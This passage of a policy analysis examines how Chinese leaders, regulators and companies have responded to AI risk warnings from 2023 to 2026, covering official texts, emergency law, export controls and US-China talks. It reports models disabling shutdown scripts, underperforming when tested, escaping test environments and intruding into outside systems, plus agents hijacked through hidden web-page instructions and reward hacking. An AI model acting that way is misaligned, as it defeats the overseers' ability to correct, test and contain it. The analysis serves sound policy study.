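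Binding rules would be better evidence of influence, especially if they restricted something the leaders wanted. Until 2023, China's AI regulations dealt mainly with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules for generative AI that were softer than the draft and gave equal emphasis to development and safety. The leadership wanted growth after zero-COVID, which appears to have mattered more than the scientists' warnings.

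### Who else the leaders hear

Sceptics reply that the views of a few famous professors do not amount to government policy. Scott Singer regards Xi's 2025 remarks as a real advance but calls the safety movement a minority position in Chinese technology circles. He and his colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to get a place in international discussions.

The leaders also meet people with the opposite message. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Few of the scientists in the table have had such access. Paul Triolo concluded from the 2025 study session that the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, the same argument the 1986 letter made. Safety researchers also compete with industry for advanced chips, which are scarce in China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues,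 in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, count safety testing among the work that needs them.

It is less clear which side the security services would take. If they treated loss of control as a threat to the Party, they could become the scientists' most powerful allies. But they would probably want to classify the evidence and build defences, and might not object to a Chinese laboratory developing the same capability in secret.

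China's AI safety community is growing. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the 2026 opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university. The institute wants to exchange researchers with similar centres abroad. As the community grows, more people can repeat a test that produces alarming results, but growth does not give any of them better access to the Standing Committee.

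Their influence would probably depend on who had produced the evidence. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a Chinese model could escape human control, Yao or Xue could vouch for the result and send it to the leaders through a channel they already use. The leaders would have little reason to suspect a foreign plot. If the result came from an American company, they would want a second opinion, and much would depend on whom they asked. Yao might say the finding confirmed what he had feared for years, while an adviser from the industry ministry might say, just as sincerely, that it showed how far ahead the Americans were.

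## What official texts say about AI risk

Officials drafting a rule usually look for wording that a leader or ministry has already approved, rather than relying on warnings from scientists such as Andrew Yao. Such wording has become much more common since April 2025. Statements by leaders and regulators and articles in Party journals have discussed AI emergencies, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, and in November 2026 the Party's theory journal published a warning about human survival.

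### Who wrote it and who must obey it

An official text in China has political authority, which depends on its author, and legal force, which depends on its form. A text can have much of one and little of the other. Every ministry has to show that it is acting on a speech by Xi, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the speech. A technical standard can set numerical requirements for companies, but it may be written by engineers with little political influence.

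Laws and regulations have the most legal force and are the best evidence of what the state is prepared to enforce, even if it enforces them in bursts. Plans assign work to agencies and usually leave the details open. Most AI standards are only "recommended", and the frameworks and practice guides of TC260, the CAC's standards committee, rank even lower. Companies still have reason to follow them. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that TC260's newest framework is not mandatory but that regulators can judge companies by it.

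Xi's speeches and the official accounts of Politburo meetings carry the most political authority. Officials learn from articles in Party journals which views are acceptable. A minister's signed essay represents the ministry's position, while a scholar's essay may show only that an editor thought the subject was safe to discuss. In February 2025, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying argued in a journal run by People's Daily that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. His essay is notable, but it did not commit any official body to that view.

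Official texts show what officials can discuss without risking their careers, and which concepts are ready to be written into rules. They are poor evidence of what leaders privately believe, or of how much economic growth they would give up to avoid a danger. They can also understate concern. In January 2020, officials publicly gave reassurances about the new virus while confidentially instructing every province to prepare for a pandemic.

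### The texts, from April 2025 to November 2026

Xinhua's official account of the Politburo's study session, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), covers Xi's speech in six paragraphs. Risk comes in the fifth, after research, chips, data and government support for the industry. There Xi asked for "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, this was one of the most specific passages on safety mechanisms in any high-level document up to then. A year earlier, the Party's Central Committee had mentioned only oversight systems. But the account does not name a particular kind of AI, so Xi may have had in mind deepfakes, runaway systems, or both.

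Two months before the session, the government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It put "artificial intelligence security" on a list of hazards that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That reading is a little generous, because the same list includes the security of network data, and the entry on AI is only a few words long. In practice, an agency that wants staff or money to prepare for AI emergencies can now point to a national plan.

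TC260 has gone into far more detail. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, it wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In Version 2.0, a year later, it added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. It also warned that extremists might obtain nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge through AI systems that look up documents while answering a question. Sheehan and Singer consider the warning about such knowledge perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that training a modern model inevitably teaches it things a weapon-maker could use. TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data out of training to address the weapons risk, and having people make the final decision at critical stages to address loss of control.

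Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes, though these risks were still only a few of nearly thirty items.

Two months later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the industry ministry, scored AI risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they were and how mature the technology behind them was. Loss of control over very advanced AI got the highest marks for harm but low marks for the other two, which made it a "medium-low priority", according to AI Safety in China. A convincing test result would raise the scores for likelihood and maturity, so CAICT could move the risk up its list without changing its method or admitting a mistake.

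These documents may emphasize a risk for reasons unrelated to its severity. The State Council's white paper on arms control, also from November 2025, called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons did not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suspects the drafters simply wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just co-hosted.

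Xi returned to the subject on July 17, 2026, in a speech to foreign guests at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and asked how humans should live with machines once they begin to think. Xinhua's commentary on the speech went further, warning that a horse without reins could turn wild and escape human control. Safety was the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places. In an AI cooperation plan published the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission listed safety seventh among eight actions.

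In September, two arms of the state published lists of AI risks a day apart, with little in common. The first came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in the CAC's magazine on September 13. He listed six risks: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign monopolies over technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. He did not include AI escaping its developers' control. Chen called for a national platform to monitor AI risks and issue warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on specific laws, as China Daily reported in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

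On September 14, 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of its framework, prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's notice *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that humans might lose control of its speed and direction. The committee calls for work on agreed norms for "catastrophic risks" and for timely measures against dangers to human survival. It still describes innovation as the first priority.

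Version 3.0 includes a box on unexpected behaviour. In it, TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case matches the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. So a Chinese standards body took foreign findings about foreign models, treated them as true and put them into national guidance within about two months. That is only level 2, and accepting the findings did not require China to give anything up. But it counts against the idea that Chinese officials reject all such evidence as propaganda.

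Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Beijing and Anthropic's Dario Amodei than people might assume, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He seems right about the dangers but much less so about the remedies. TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips as a supply-chain safety risk, and Chen made a similar complaint in his fourth point. Amodei's essay therefore shares an official Chinese concern when it warns about runaway AI, but the tighter chip controls it asks for would worsen another risk on China's list.

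The strongest words came in an essay on the global governance of AI, signed "Qing Yuan" and published in Qiushi on November 16, 2026. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military accidents, the author describes a "more alarming" risk that AI could escape human control. The author writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

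Matt Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also gives reasons for caution: some readers may mistake the essay for the journal's own view, it contains no call to slow down, and the Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The timing is another reason for caution, since Xi met Trump three days later and a text about shared dangers suited the occasion. Still, editors at the Party's theory journal are unlikely to have printed a claim about human extinction that they expected the leadership to dislike. The essay probably shows that the idea is now respectable, but it is little evidence of whether Xi holds it.

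Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends that they first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would presumably want to start with other subjects.

### What comes first

| Text | What comes first | Where the worst dangers appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
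| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Research, chips and applications | "Unprecedented risks", unspecified, near the end |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Flaws inside the technology itself | Weapons knowledge and loss of control, among nearly thirty risks |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Openness and innovation | Human control, in the second of four points |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Threats to the political system | Attacks on critical infrastructure come second; loss of control is absent |
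| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | False or invented answers | In the preface, the principles and the last group of risks |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Deepfakes and biased algorithms | Last in its list of cross-border dangers, as the most alarming |

The order in which official texts raise topics is only a rough guide to their priority. TC260 sorts risks by where they arise, and lists invented answers first because they arise inside the model. The Qiushi essay builds up to its worst case. Order probably means more in Xi's speeches, which always mention development before safety.

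The texts are also less independent than they look. Framework 3.0 and the Qiushi essay share a long, nearly identical sentence about building a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Parts of it repeat Xi's words at the 2025 session and in Shanghai. When five documents repeat a leader's phrase, that is good evidence that officials have to use it, but not that they separately judged the danger to be real. New details, such as the shutdown scripts in Framework 3.0, are more informative because someone had to decide to add them.

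The difference between Chen's list and TC260's matters for a forecast. If the MSS and TC260 received the same alarming test result, the MSS would probably ask which enemy could use the model, which leads to secrecy and stronger defences. TC260 would probably ask why the safeguards failed, which leads to rules for developers. Nobody outside the system knows which of them would brief the Standing Committee first.

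### The four phases of an emergency

Xi's request for monitoring, warning and response uses the terms of Chinese disaster management. The Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007, divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. The right-hand column lists the measures Zhang and colleagues suggest for AI.

| Phase | In a flood | With a dangerous AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and preparedness | Build dykes and plan evacuations | Fix danger thresholds and safeguards in advance; agree on standard tests; open reporting channels to the government |
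| Monitoring and early warning | Measure river levels and issue alerts | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests; have computing providers look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Evacuate people and repair breaches | Fix the fault, cut off access to the model and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Rebuild and investigate | Investigate without blame, update the safeguards and rehearse |

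In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to emergencies at generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The categories come from a 2023 standard on security incidents, which was presumably designed more for hackers and data leaks than for models that deceive their testers. The guidelines also concern services that companies already offer, so they are least helpful during training.

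Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. An AI-assisted attack on a large city's hospitals could easily meet that threshold without threatening humanity as a whole.

### Filling the first two phases

Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations are weakest at the stage before an emergency begins, and they put more weight on prevention than on emergency response. They propose that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy, a published plan that links tests for dangerous capabilities to safeguards prepared in advance.

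Suppose a company in Hangzhou is about to train a new model. In the first phase, before training starts, it sets a threshold, for example that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. It also decides what it will do if the model reaches that threshold, such as guarding the trained parameters against theft, blocking certain questions and cancelling the public release. In the second phase, the company tests the model at fixed intervals during training. If a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards apply at once, so the company doesn't have to debate them when it has the most to lose by stopping.

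Chinese regulators could take most of a template from a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and specifies question sets for some of the tests. Regulators could also borrow reporting rules from abroad. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI asks companies to report within two days any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

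Voluntary safety policies have a poor record. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should make such policies compulsory, since a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

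Compulsion would help with that problem, but it would give developers, who would still run most of the tests, a reason to report results just inside the limit, as "death ceilings" did for the provinces. Outside inspectors could reduce the cheating. They would help less with the behaviour described in TC260's box, because a model that notices a test and hides its abilities could deceive even honest companies and inspectors. The second phase depends on tests that work, and nobody can yet be sure that they do for this danger.

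The "blameless" investigation in the last phase may be the hardest part for China to adopt. Engineers speak more freely when nobody will punish them for it. But the Party dismissed senior officials after SARS and again after the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, and anyone in the AI industry who remembers this will be careful about what they volunteer.

### The AI law

TC260's guidance becomes compulsory only if a regulator or parliament requires it. The State Council announced plans for an AI Law in 2023, but parliament's later plans were vaguer. In late 2025, AI Safety in China judged that the government did not consider the law urgent. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wants an AI law, conceded that China's lawyers did not agree on the need for one.

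Officials changed their tone in 2026. According to the technology site TMTPost, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission said on July 31 that it would speed up work on the AI Law, though he listed this after faster innovation and wider use of AI. In August a senior diplomat told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. On November 3 the commission's Wang Ruomeng promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let them test products under supervision.

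None of these announcements came with a date. The financial site East Money reported that Wang pointed to the year's AI security incidents and told reporters that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. But the commission's main job is economic growth, and the reported plans don't mention catastrophe. A law based on these plans might deal mostly with data, computing and liability, and leave frontier risks to later standards.

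A shock could change Chinese AI law quickly, because scholars have drafts ready. A group led by Zhou published the third version of a model law in March 2025. It would license high-risk uses of AI, protect whistleblowers who report major dangers or falsified safety assessments, and give them a dedicated channel to the central government. In a separate essay, Zhou argued that the State Council should have explicit power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies under strict conditions. Drafting of the Biosecurity Law also began without urgency, but the law passed eight months after Xi asked for it.

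The State Council would probably not need Zhou's clause in order to act, since it froze nuclear approvals in 2011 without waiting for a nuclear safety law. The clause would matter more for precision, because agreed triggers and a defined scope would let officials stop one dangerous line of work and give them less reason to shut down everything similar.

### What the state can already order

The government has considerable powers over developers even without an AI law. The 2023 registration rules let the CAC keep a new public AI service off the market by withholding approval. The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Under the Emergency Response Law, local governments facing a disaster can forbid the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. These powers would cover a data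 centre if read broadly. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public order, with the State Council's approval.

Computing may be the most practical place to intervene, because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, housed in buildings that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could watch for models that copy themselves without permission and cut off those models' access to hardware. This is only a proposal, and they describe no binding rule that requires providers to watch for such copying.

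These emergency powers are better suited to disasters than to warnings. The law defines an emergency as something that happens suddenly and causes, or may cause, serious harm to society. A provincial governor could use these powers on the day that AI agents shut down the hospitals. But a laboratory report that a model might one day evade control describes no sudden event and, so far, no harm. An official who closed a data centre because of such a report would be taking a legal and political risk, so everybody would wait for Beijing to decide.

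### What the rules miss

China has almost no binding rules on catastrophic risk. The main standard for testing generative AI services, from April 2025, covers 31 kinds of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules as a whole deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt from registration, even if they help train their successors. TC260 says self-improvement needs watching, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next one to be "fully self-training".

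Officials admit that testing is another weak point. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China lacked regular professional tests of model safeguards and of hidden flaws in open-source components, according to CCTV News's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). CAICT has observed that foreign tests focus on frontier risks, while Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with Chinese laws and values.

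CAICT has begun to study the more dangerous subjects. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.AI abroad). People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium. By publishing these results, CAICT showed that a state institute can report bad news about leading Chinese companies when the danger is a familiar one like hacking.

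The largest gap concerns open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The committee is almost as critical of closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect their safeguards. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy in version 2.0 unsatisfying, since it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. The government keeps encouraging open release, with success. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, cited by ifeng, found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of the world's open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. The state's powers over companies, buildings and networks inside China do not extend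 to copies already abroad.

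## How Beijing has acted on AI warnings so far

A government can easily publish a warning about AI, so what Beijing has done after real alarms is better evidence of how it would respond to a worse one. Several such alarms have reached Beijing since late 2022, and for each we can compare the signal, the response and the delay between them. This evidence is rather weak because the alarms differed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what drove each response, and because none involved a catastrophe.

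### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but did not accept users from China. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao soon offered ready-made accounts. The authorities acted against such workarounds before they had any rules for generative AI, according to Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The CAC published draft rules on April 11, 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. It took comments until May 10, approved a revised text internally on May 23, and published it with six other agencies on July 10. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three months between draft and final text unusually quick.

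So binding rules, a level 3 response, came 222 days after the signal. In the meantime they had become much milder:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic and accurate | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" it |
| Illegal output | Keep the model from producing it again, within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
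| Serious violations | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt, if the public in China gets no service |

Sun and Zeng think the changes came at least partly from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. Legal scholars also contributed. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points to an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, describes how experts shaped the amendments.

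The CAC relaxed the demands that were expensive or technically impossible to meet, but kept the political ones. Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people still need a security assessment, and the final text added a requirement that users uphold "Core Socialist Values". It also allowed the CAC to have foreign services blocked. By September 4, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, 11 companies had reportedly received approval to serve the public.

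For catastrophic risk, the most important change is the exemption for research and internal use. A company can train a dangerous model and use it in-house without entering the CAC's system. According to Zhang, China's approach to frontier models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", and does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This arrangement corresponds to ordinary reporting with a low chance of discovery in the earlier worked example.

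*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains the softening as part of a broader pattern, in which Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 depending on how leaders saw China's technological position and its economy. In 2023 they saw a weak economy and an American lead. If this pattern holds, leaders who feel that China has nearly caught up should be more willing to impose limits, which would make a strong response to a warning more likely now than in 2023.

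### Five weeks with OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on a person's own computer and can open files, browse the web and send messages for them. In early 2026 companies and consumers across China rushed to try it.

On February 5, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China. On March 11, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, had just received notices against installing it on office computers. Some had to report existing copies so they could be checked and possibly removed. Particle News' *China curbs OpenClaw on government systems as regulators publish security guidance* adds that some notices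 covered personal phones connected to official networks, while other institutions allowed the program with prior approval. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

The national cybersecurity response centre followed with a warning that attackers could hijack the agent by hiding instructions in web pages. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot, which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program, and in May three agencies issued their joint policy on agents.

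The OpenClaw notices were binding orders, which puts them at level 3, but they bound only the state's own offices and companies. Beijing gave ordinary users advice and never banned OpenClaw for the public. It still acted very fast, in five weeks, even though no disaster had happened. It helped that several agencies already had the job of warning about bad software, and that the notices hurt no important Chinese developer.

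The response centre's advice also covered agents that misread what their users want, a milder problem related to loss of control. The problem got attention because it came with a software vulnerability, through an agency that deals with hackers. A more serious warning about runaway agents might spread fastest the same way.

### Mythos as a weapon and as a warning

When Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, it reported two separate dangers. The model had found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. It had also escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet.

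Chinese readers mostly discussed the model's hacking ability. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few observers in China who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. One anonymous security researcher told a Chinese technology outlet that if the claims were all true, half the profession might as well jump into a river, but later admitted to exaggerating. The reactions that ChinaTalk translated also cover Anthropic's business strategy and China's lack of access to the model, but they hardly mention the escape.

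Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC explained that exclusion from Mythos mattered because Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software as everyone else. American firms with access to Mythos could find and repair flaws in that software first, while Chinese firms had to search for them without it. On this view, the danger was that Chinese firms would find the flaws too late, and the natural remedy was to build a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. By July, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

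The government took its first visible steps after about two months. On June 16 a Tsinghua University centre co-hosted a seminar on Mythos and financial risk, attended by nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). By then officials, reportedly led by the commerce ministry, were also meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets these talks as an attempt to gain the kind of control that Washington had over Mythos.

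In July the financial regulator proposed requiring banks and insurers to report the worst cyber incidents every two hours until resolved, and holding executives accountable for severe failures. Caixin's *China Proposes Strict Cybersecurity Rules for Banks, Insurers* (2026) reports that the rules would also apply to ordinary outages and data leaks, so Mythos may have had little to do with them.

The strongest measure came on October 16, 192 days after the announcement, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of large models trained on what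 the state classes as "core data". Officials called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The revision also covered solar power and biomedicine, so Mythos was probably one of several causes.

If the ministries adopt the draft, it will be a level 3 measure and the first binding check on the export of Chinese open-weight models. But the check may be light. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, both companies had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, six days after the draft appeared. Neither company immediately commented. In six days, regulators could check paperwork and perhaps confirm earlier tests,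 but they could hardly examine a frontier model for dangerous behaviour.

The draft also doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). One argument for this exemption is safety, because a company can monitor an online service and cut off a criminal, but can't do so once the criminal has the weights. However, Beijing would also arrive at the same rule if it wanted to keep Chinese technology in Chinese hands. The rule also doesn't restrict anyone who develops such a model inside China.

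Compliance Week expects Beijing to respond to China's own "Mythos moment" by extending the filing system it has run since 2023. The October draft partly fits that prediction because it relies on registration, but two other ministries would run it.

Beijing did all this without having suffered an attack. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that when the minister of state security named Mythos as a danger in September, he did not claim that anyone had used it against China. So Chinese officials will act on a capability that a foreign company reports, before it does them any harm. They responded by strengthening defences and controlling who gets the technology.

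### The rejected slowdown

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, a consensus The Straits Times called rare. Beijing had dismissed the idea by September 14. The foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

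This refusal was Beijing's fastest response, but it is limited evidence of how Beijing views the danger, because the offer also served American interests. Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", The News International reported, and he still wanted tighter chip controls. A Chinese official who fully believed the warnings about runaway AI could still have rejected that offer. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

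A fairer test would be to offer Beijing a slowdown that left China no further behind, with inspections that both sides could carry out. No one has made that offer. Beijing's refusal in September therefore supports the forecast that it would dismiss American warnings as a manoeuvre, but only for warnings that come with American terms.

### Talks with Washington

China has been much more willing to talk about AI risk than to slow down, though that willingness took time. A former official in the Biden administration recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder". It became willing to talk after seeing that the world expected China and the United States to lead, and that talking had little downside. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*,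 the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Official talks then lapsed for about two years. On April 24, 2026, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during the visit, which ran from May 13 to 15, and that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on May 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements,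 according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Geopolitechs credits Mythos with reviving US-China talks on AI, mostly because the model alarmed Washington. If American officials believed that China would soon have a similar model, they needed China to guard it. China seems to have accepted an American initiative rather than proposed its own. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that People's Daily published a commentary on June 1 that attached conditions to the talks.

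In September, after another summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could become the main way for a foreign laboratory's findings to reach Beijing with official backing, but its value will depend on who receives the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and that China has a similar problem with its many ministries. A report about an escaped model could therefore reach a diplomat who cannot judge it and has to find an agency that can.

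Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Their governments' accounts of what they said about AI have little in common:

| Source | What the two leaders agreed or said |
| --- | --- |
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed; no details |
| Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |
| The Chinese account | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

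Catherine Thorbecke compared the first and last of these in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America, which reported Bessent's remark, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The omission is significant because Beijing included the 2024 nuclear understanding in its own account. Either the leaders discussed military AI without settling anything, or China agreed to something it did not want to put in writing.

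The Chinese phrase is broader than Bessent's and commits China to less, since Xi had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July. It sets no threshold and provides no basis for inspecting a laboratory. All this somewhat supports the forecast that Beijing would bargain over a shared danger. So far, though, China has offered to talk and share information but not to limit its own models in return for anything.

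Geopolitechs lists reasons Beijing might not cooperate with Washington. Chinese analysts suspect American motives, worry that joint tests would let American spies see inside Chinese models, and doubt that Washington would keep a promise after the next election. A Chinese leader could share all these concerns and still fear AI.

### What the developers do

Chinese companies have begun to limit dangerous capabilities, though unevenly and mostly without being publicly ordered to. The clearest case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still well above the previous model's 33%.

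This was a real but limited sacrifice. Companies rarely give up performance on purpose, but the model kept more than four fifths of the gain. Its score rose by 48 points, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so anyone with the right data can now try to train the missing skills back in.

No published rule required Moonshot to do this. The draft export controls on malicious code had come out a week earlier, but a company cannot remove material from its training data and retrain a large model in a week, so Moonshot must have decided before the draft appeared. Officials had been consulting the industry since June, so Moonshot might have heard about the controls in advance, although Reuters did not name it among the companies in those talks. It might also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or have worried about hackers. Outsiders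 cannot tell whether Moonshot acted voluntarily or officials informally asked it to.

Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task without doing it. That work is relevant to loss of control, but DeepSeek would have reason to do it anyway because it improves the product. In February, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of agents.

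Promises of this kind have not meant much in the past. Chinese companies did not fulfill their Seoul promises, and Elmgren notes that DeepSeek stayed out of a second round of commitments. DeepSeek also published the weights of its V3.2 model without documenting any safety tests.

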